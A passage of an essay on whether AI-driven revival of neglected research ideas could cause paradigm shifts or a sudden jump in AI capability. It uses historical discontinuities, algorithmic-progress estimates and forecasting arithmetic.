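Researchers could get better evidence from changes in access that were unrelated to a paper's quality. For instance, libraries digitised journals at different times. If neglected papers in the journals digitised first came into use sooner than similar papers elsewhere, poor access must have delayed the use of some of them. Researchers would still have to check whether this earlier use had led any field to change its methods and standards.

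### Revolutions without a crisis

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, is more hopeful. In *The next scientific revolution won't come from scientists*, he reads Kuhn as arguing that revolutions happen only in a crisis. Kuhn's main example was light, which physicists struggled to explain in Newtonian terms until relativity and quantum theory replaced that framework. The introduction to Fuller's essay suggests that we may no longer need to wait for a crisis. AI could mine all scientific knowledge, including research that nobody reads, and give it to people outside the professions. Fuller also told Times Higher Education that AI systems, free of intellectual fashions, might find new insights across far more disciplines than one researcher could cover.

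According to the essay's subtitle, 80% of studies are ignored. Only 21.5% of papers from 1980 had no citations after twenty years, though a paper with two perfunctory citations may also have been ignored. Fuller's doubt that a crisis is necessary for a paradigm shift is better supported. Few geologists in the 1950s seem to have thought their field was in crisis, but new data from the oceans still changed geologists' minds.

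The Kuhnian objection is that a paradigm belongs to a community of specialists. An outsider with an AI system could have shown geologists in 1930 every fossil that supported Wegener, and they would have replied, reasonably, that he had no mechanism to explain how continents move. Specialists also have the training and equipment, and they control journals and jobs. If non-experts revive a thousand neglected ideas, specialists will have to decide which deserve attention, using their existing standards. Fuller might answer that he wants to change who does science, but that is a different kind of revolution from a shift within geology or genetics.

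One reply to the objection is that demonstrations can persuade people when arguments have not. Computer vision researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but they switched to them within a few years of one striking contest result. AI agents could produce many such demonstrations at low cost, at least for ideas that can be implemented as software.

However, that result persuaded people because everyone in the field already agreed that mislabelling fewer pictures was better. Weldon and Bateson had no such agreed test. Weldon doubted that the colours of peas were as distinct as Mendel's categories required, and more peas would hardly have settled whether exceptions refuted the theory. Demonstrations should therefore work best where a revived idea wins by the old standards and new standards follow later, and help least where the standards themselves are in dispute.

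A more radical reply is that AI agents may do much of the research themselves. An agent can start over with new instructions, whereas a human specialist who changes paradigm may have to give up twenty years of expertise. A laboratory could also assign 50 agents to the accepted theory and 50 to a neglected rival for a year. Few human communities would devote half their effort to an idea that most members consider wrong. An arrangement like this could shorten the period in which a good idea has too few supporters to develop it, if the agents can run the necessary tests.

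But agents learn from the existing literature and may pick up its assumptions. The best designs from ASI-Arch, for example, relied mostly on proven components. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, whereas de Vries, Correns and Bateson disagreed with one another. Human communities would still decide which results to fund, build or give to patients, so they would keep some influence even where machines did most of the work.

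## Whether a revived idea could cause a sudden jump in AI capability

A revived idea could change how AI researchers work without suddenly making their systems much better. Computer vision changed this way after 2012, and its error rate ended up only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. A future revival might do more, but AI is already improving quickly, so the gain would have to be large to stand out as a sudden jump.

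### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record. It calls a jump substantial if the result is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers found at least one substantial jump in 20 trends and at least one large jump in 15. In total, 63 events produced 88 substantial jumps. But many of the trends were so short or irregular that a jump might mean little, and the researchers judged that only ten events had clearly put a trend at least a century ahead. They had also chosen trends in which they expected jumps, so a typical technology probably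 has fewer.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined the causes of these ten events. Some happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

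Two of the ten jumps came soon after a basic scientific discovery. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. An atomic bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times TNT's power, but only after a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The other jump was in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found it at roughly that temperature in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

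Other jumps had little to do with new ideas. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought a ship that size was worth building. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than routine engineering does, but she noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change.

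### How good the idea would have to be

AI methods improve so quickly that even a very good idea may equal only a few years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on a single scale of capability. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so that each year's methods need about a sixth as much computing as the previous year's for the same performance. An idea that divides the computing requirement by G is therefore worth

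$$\text{years of progress}=\frac{\ln G}{\ln 6}$$

If a year of AI progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing, an idea equivalent to a 10-fold increase would provide about 1.3 years of progress, and one equivalent to a 100-fold increase would provide about 2.6 years. A ten-year jump would require a gain of about 60 million times (6¹⁰).

A 60-million-fold gain is so extreme that a model now needing 10²⁶ operations to train would need only about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. A single modern graphics processor, doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could train it in a little over an hour.

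The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of ordinary progress. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that most published rates mix different things. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the computing requirement halves every eight months, or falls a little under threefold a year. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method, excluding better data and better use of chips, have been worth only about 30% a year since 2018.

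| Gain from the idea | Years, if methods improve 6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 times | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 times | 5.1 | 8.4 | 35 |
| 60 million times | 10 | 16 | 68 |

On Byrnes's figure, an idea equivalent to a 14-fold increase in computing would advance learning methods by ten years. But the capabilities users notice also depend on data, chips and spending. If computing for training also grows fourfold a year, an idea equivalent to a 100-fold increase would put capability only about a year and a half ahead.

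Even a small discontinuity can matter, because a year of AI progress is now large. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The arithmetic also assumes that the old methods could have reached the same performance with enough computing. If an idea gave AI an ability that the old methods could not have produced with any amount of computing, G would have no finite value and the formula would not apply.

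### The case for a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that a few insights could be decisive. He often compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are built on much the same plan as ours. Only humans have built cities and rockets, so fairly modest changes in brain design may have had enormous effects. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to discuss, in which a small team builds an unimpressive system that improves itself. Within days, weeks or months, and with very little computing power, it becomes far more intelligent than people.

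Byrnes expects something similar, though not from language models. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview, he predicts that language models will level off and that the next kind of AI will resemble the brain. It would use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to predict how well they will turn out. Byrnes argues that such a system wouldn't need a huge stock of human text or much computing power to train. Researchers could therefore test new versions quickly, and whoever discovered the method would probably already own more than enough chips.

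The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but it gives only a vague idea of how much computing could be saved. Rough estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so thirty years of learning would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would therefore have used between one and 10,000 times as many as the brain. A 10,000-fold saving would equal about five years of progress at the sixfold rate. This comparison may understate the effect, since a person can do some things that such a model can't, but it also leaves out the work that evolution did before the learning began.

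The actor-critic method dates from the early 1980s and has been in use ever since, so reviving it can't be the missing step. If Byrnes is right, the missing step is understanding how the brain uses it. Part of that understanding might well lie unnoticed in the neuroscience literature, which is enormous and which few AI researchers read. An AI system that connected the two fields could help, although nobody knows whether neuroscientists have already published enough for this to work.

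### The case for gradual improvement

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues that weaker versions of an important technology usually come first. Before anyone builds an AI that can do all of a chemist's work, somebody will probably build one that does a third of it badly but is still worth selling. That attracts money and talent, and the technology then improves in steps.

This argument is convincing for ideas that many people are pursuing, but less so for a neglected idea, because people may not have built weaker versions of it. Christiano could reply that an idea with obvious potential would not stay neglected in an industry that spends so much on research. The history of diffusion models partly supports him, since it took five years and several intermediate steps to get from the first paper to good pictures.

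Byrnes argues that part of the gradual view implies that a new paradigm would arrive suddenly. He loosely associates Christiano with the belief that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available data and chips. If that belief is right, a new paradigm would also approach its limits quickly. The opposing belief is that every method needs thousands of person-years of small improvements, which together make an enormous difference. Byrnes thinks the record of language models favours the first belief, because core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since researchers adopted the Transformer. He cautions that he is no expert on training language models and that one such history isn't strong evidence.

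The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, has used citations to argue that AI progress is not unusually *lumpy*, meaning concentrated in a few large advances. In every field, a few papers receive a large share of the citations. If AI advanced through a few decisive insights, we might expect its citations to be more concentrated than those of other fields. But Hanson points out that citation distributions have much the same shape across fields once we adjust for the average number of citations per paper.

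Citations can't support much of this argument because they are a poor measure of how much an invention improves performance. The paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, is among the most cited in science. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a gain of less than twofold from better methods of this kind. Dormant ideas also have hardly any citations, so the distribution of citations can't show how many valuable ones remain.

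AI could still make a sudden jump even if its progress is no lumpier than that of other fields. Physics has an ordinary citation distribution, but it produced the atomic bomb, which AI Impacts counts as a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Hanson's evidence is a fair reply to the claim that AI research is special, but we can infer little from it about the chance of one very large advance.

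### Where past gains came from

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computing each version needed to reach the same quality.

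Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and they overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, including the one from replacing long short-term memory (LSTM) with the Transformer, a modern Transformer would have had a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM. The actual advantage was 7.9-fold in the small models the team trained.

Two inventions, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, became much more valuable as models grew. Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 model, corrected an earlier rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more training text. The team could reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. It attributes 352-fold to the Transformer and 3.7-fold to Chinchilla scaling, which together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

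These figures are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. The team also doesn't know which rule companies followed before 2022. The two teams disagree about whether some inventions gain value with scale, an effect the 2024 study judged negligible. Gundlach's team at least tested this with controlled experiments, whereas the earlier study relied on inference from published results.

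If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one invention, the Transformer, accounts for most of the progress in AI methods. Still, its appearance in 2017 did not cause a jump equal to ten years of progress. The researchers estimate that, at the scale of models trained that year, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much computing to match a Transformer. That gain equals 2.4 years of progress at today's rate of sixfold a year, or about five years at the slower average rate from 2012 to 2023. The rest of the Transformer's advantage emerged gradually as companies trained larger models.

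Byrnes gives an example in which the learning method contributed fairly little. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could match GPT-2's performance for $73, about 600 times less. He guesses that the savings came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning methods (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better training text (8-fold).

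### Gains that small trials miss

An idea whose value grows with scale may look useless in a small trial. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls as C^−α with the old method and as C^−β with the new one, where C is the amount of computing and β is larger than α. The new method then reduces the computing needed by a factor of

$$f(C)=k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

where C is now the amount the old method would need and k is a constant. Take an invented idea for which the exponent 1 − α/β is 1/3 and the gain is 0.5 at 10¹⁸ operations, so that at this size it doubles the cost.

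| Computing with the old method (operations) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.5 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.3 |
| 10²² | 11 |
| 10²⁴ | 50 |
| 10²⁶ | 232 |

Someone who tested the idea only at the smallest scale would reject it, and others who read about the failure might ignore it for years. This may have happened to good ideas from the 1990s, when nobody could run a large trial.

Neglect would then also make the eventual surprise bigger. If researchers had followed this idea from the start, they would have switched to it at about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, where the two methods are equal. Its advantage would then have widened gradually, bending the trend without a jump. If nobody tries it until training runs reach 10²⁶ operations, the whole 232-fold gain arrives at once.

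Even so, the jump would be modest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With an exponent of ⅓, the hidden gain would grow by about 60% a year (4.1^⅓ ≈ 1.6). Ten years of neglect after the methods become equal would produce a 110-fold gain, equivalent to 2.6 years of progress. A jump equivalent to ten years of progress would take about 38 years of neglect. The exponent is hypothetical, and a smaller one would make the wait longer.

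A tester can discover such an idea without running a full-sized trial. In trials at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, the gain would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 to 2.3, and the largest trial would take one graphics processor about three days. An AI agent that reruns old ideas should therefore test each one at several sizes.

A better method may also have to wait for more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which capability is

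$$\text{capability}=\min(A,T)\cdot T$$

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T also rises. In such a world, a literature search could turn up a brilliant method and the trend line would not move.

Reality is probably less extreme. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that companies probably compare each new model with quite recent methods, so growth in computing power doesn't inflate their estimates of progress much. In his hypothetical example, a year's improvement looks like about 3.3-fold when the new model also uses three times the computing power, and is still 2.5-fold when computing power stays fixed.

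### The present pace

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, provide a recent test. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, a rise of about 0.17 a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 2.16. At the earlier rate, that gain of 0.35 would have taken about 2.1 years, but it came in less than three months, a discontinuity of a little under two years. This estimate is rough because it rests on three models.

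*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, while GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results. This technique is decades old, but everyone in the field already knew about it, so the largest recent jump in capability did not come from reviving a neglected idea.

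Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more to the recent growth in capability than extra computing has. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time.

Progress has since sped up further, at least at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR sent staff to the company for eleven weeks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems that help with the research.

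Anthropic's speed-up may instead be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and looks much the same. This explanation is plausible because each company shows only one doubling. It also fits the data in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

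Under either explanation, a change in methods or tools made the trend steeper, with at most a small jump at the start. This is more like the case of superconductors than that of the atomic bomb, because the new ceramics also began a period of much faster progress.

### Whether present methods are enough

A sudden jump from a revived idea is more likely if present methods are about to stop producing progress. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before most of the results of 2026, and many respondents might answer differently now. "Current approaches" is also vague, so someone who thought reinforcement learning or better memory was necessary could have agreed with the majority without expecting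 a new paradigm. It is also unclear from the answers whether the missing ideas have already been published.

Forecasts are also a poor guide to paradigm shifts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

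Todd's findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that progress will stay slow, but they don't show that a paradigm shift made progress faster than forecast. More computing, more reinforcement learning and AI help with research could all have done that, and language models built on Transformers achieved most of these results. If anything, the forecasts were too low partly because existing methods kept working better than people expected, which weakens the case that AI needs a forgotten idea.

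### What a forecaster would have to estimate

A forecaster must first estimate the chance that a suitable idea exists and that somebody will find it in the period of interest. Counting dormant ideas in machine learning can't provide this estimate, because the known ones are those that people eventually took up. The known cases suggest that specialists usually knew about the important old ideas, which lowers the chance that a search will uncover a great one. AI could also revive several smaller ideas at once. If three ideas each gave the same gain as 10 times the computing, and their gains multiplied, together they would equal 3.9 years of progress, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gains would overlap.

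Single improvements have usually produced less than a twofold gain, but the Transformer produced about a 77-fold gain when it appeared. A forecaster might therefore treat a 100-fold gain as a rare success and a 10,000-fold gain as possible only if something like Byrnes's brain-like paradigm exists.

How quickly an idea is scaled up determines whether anyone sees a jump. An idea worth a 100-fold increase in computing adds 2.6 years of progress. If a company puts it to full use within three months, progress during those months is about 11 times as fast as usual. If engineers need three years to make it work in large models, progress is only about 1.9 times as fast, the same as METR's central estimate for Anthropic. An efficient idea would be faster to scale up because it needs less computing. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processors needs about a month for 10²⁶ operations but only seven hours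 for 10²⁴. However, software and chips designed for Transformers might delay an unusual idea for much longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that someone finds such an idea within five years, a 20% chance that it improves capability at least as much as 100 times the computing power would, and a 50% chance that a company can scale it up within six months. The chance of a visible jump of two and a half years or more is then 3%. Someone who gave Byrnes's scenario a good chance would get a much higher figure, mainly by raising the 20%.

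Who benefits depends partly on how long one laboratory could keep the idea private. Leading companies are usually close in capability. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress. A company that kept a 100-fold improvement to itself could be more than two years ahead. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. So a company can keep a model private for some months.

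Companies also try to protect their methods. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that some improvements might not spread because they suit only one company's models, chips and software. But more groups can use a method that needs little computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of Kaplan's figures, backslashN worries that the low computing totals would make it harder to control the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters. Another participant replies that "most" Claude models may not include the most capable ones.

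A revived idea would be harder to keep secret than a new one, because its main part would already be published. Rivals would only need to learn which paper to read, which they could do through a rumour or a departing employee. If an AI system had found the paper, a rival with a similar system might find it by running the same search.
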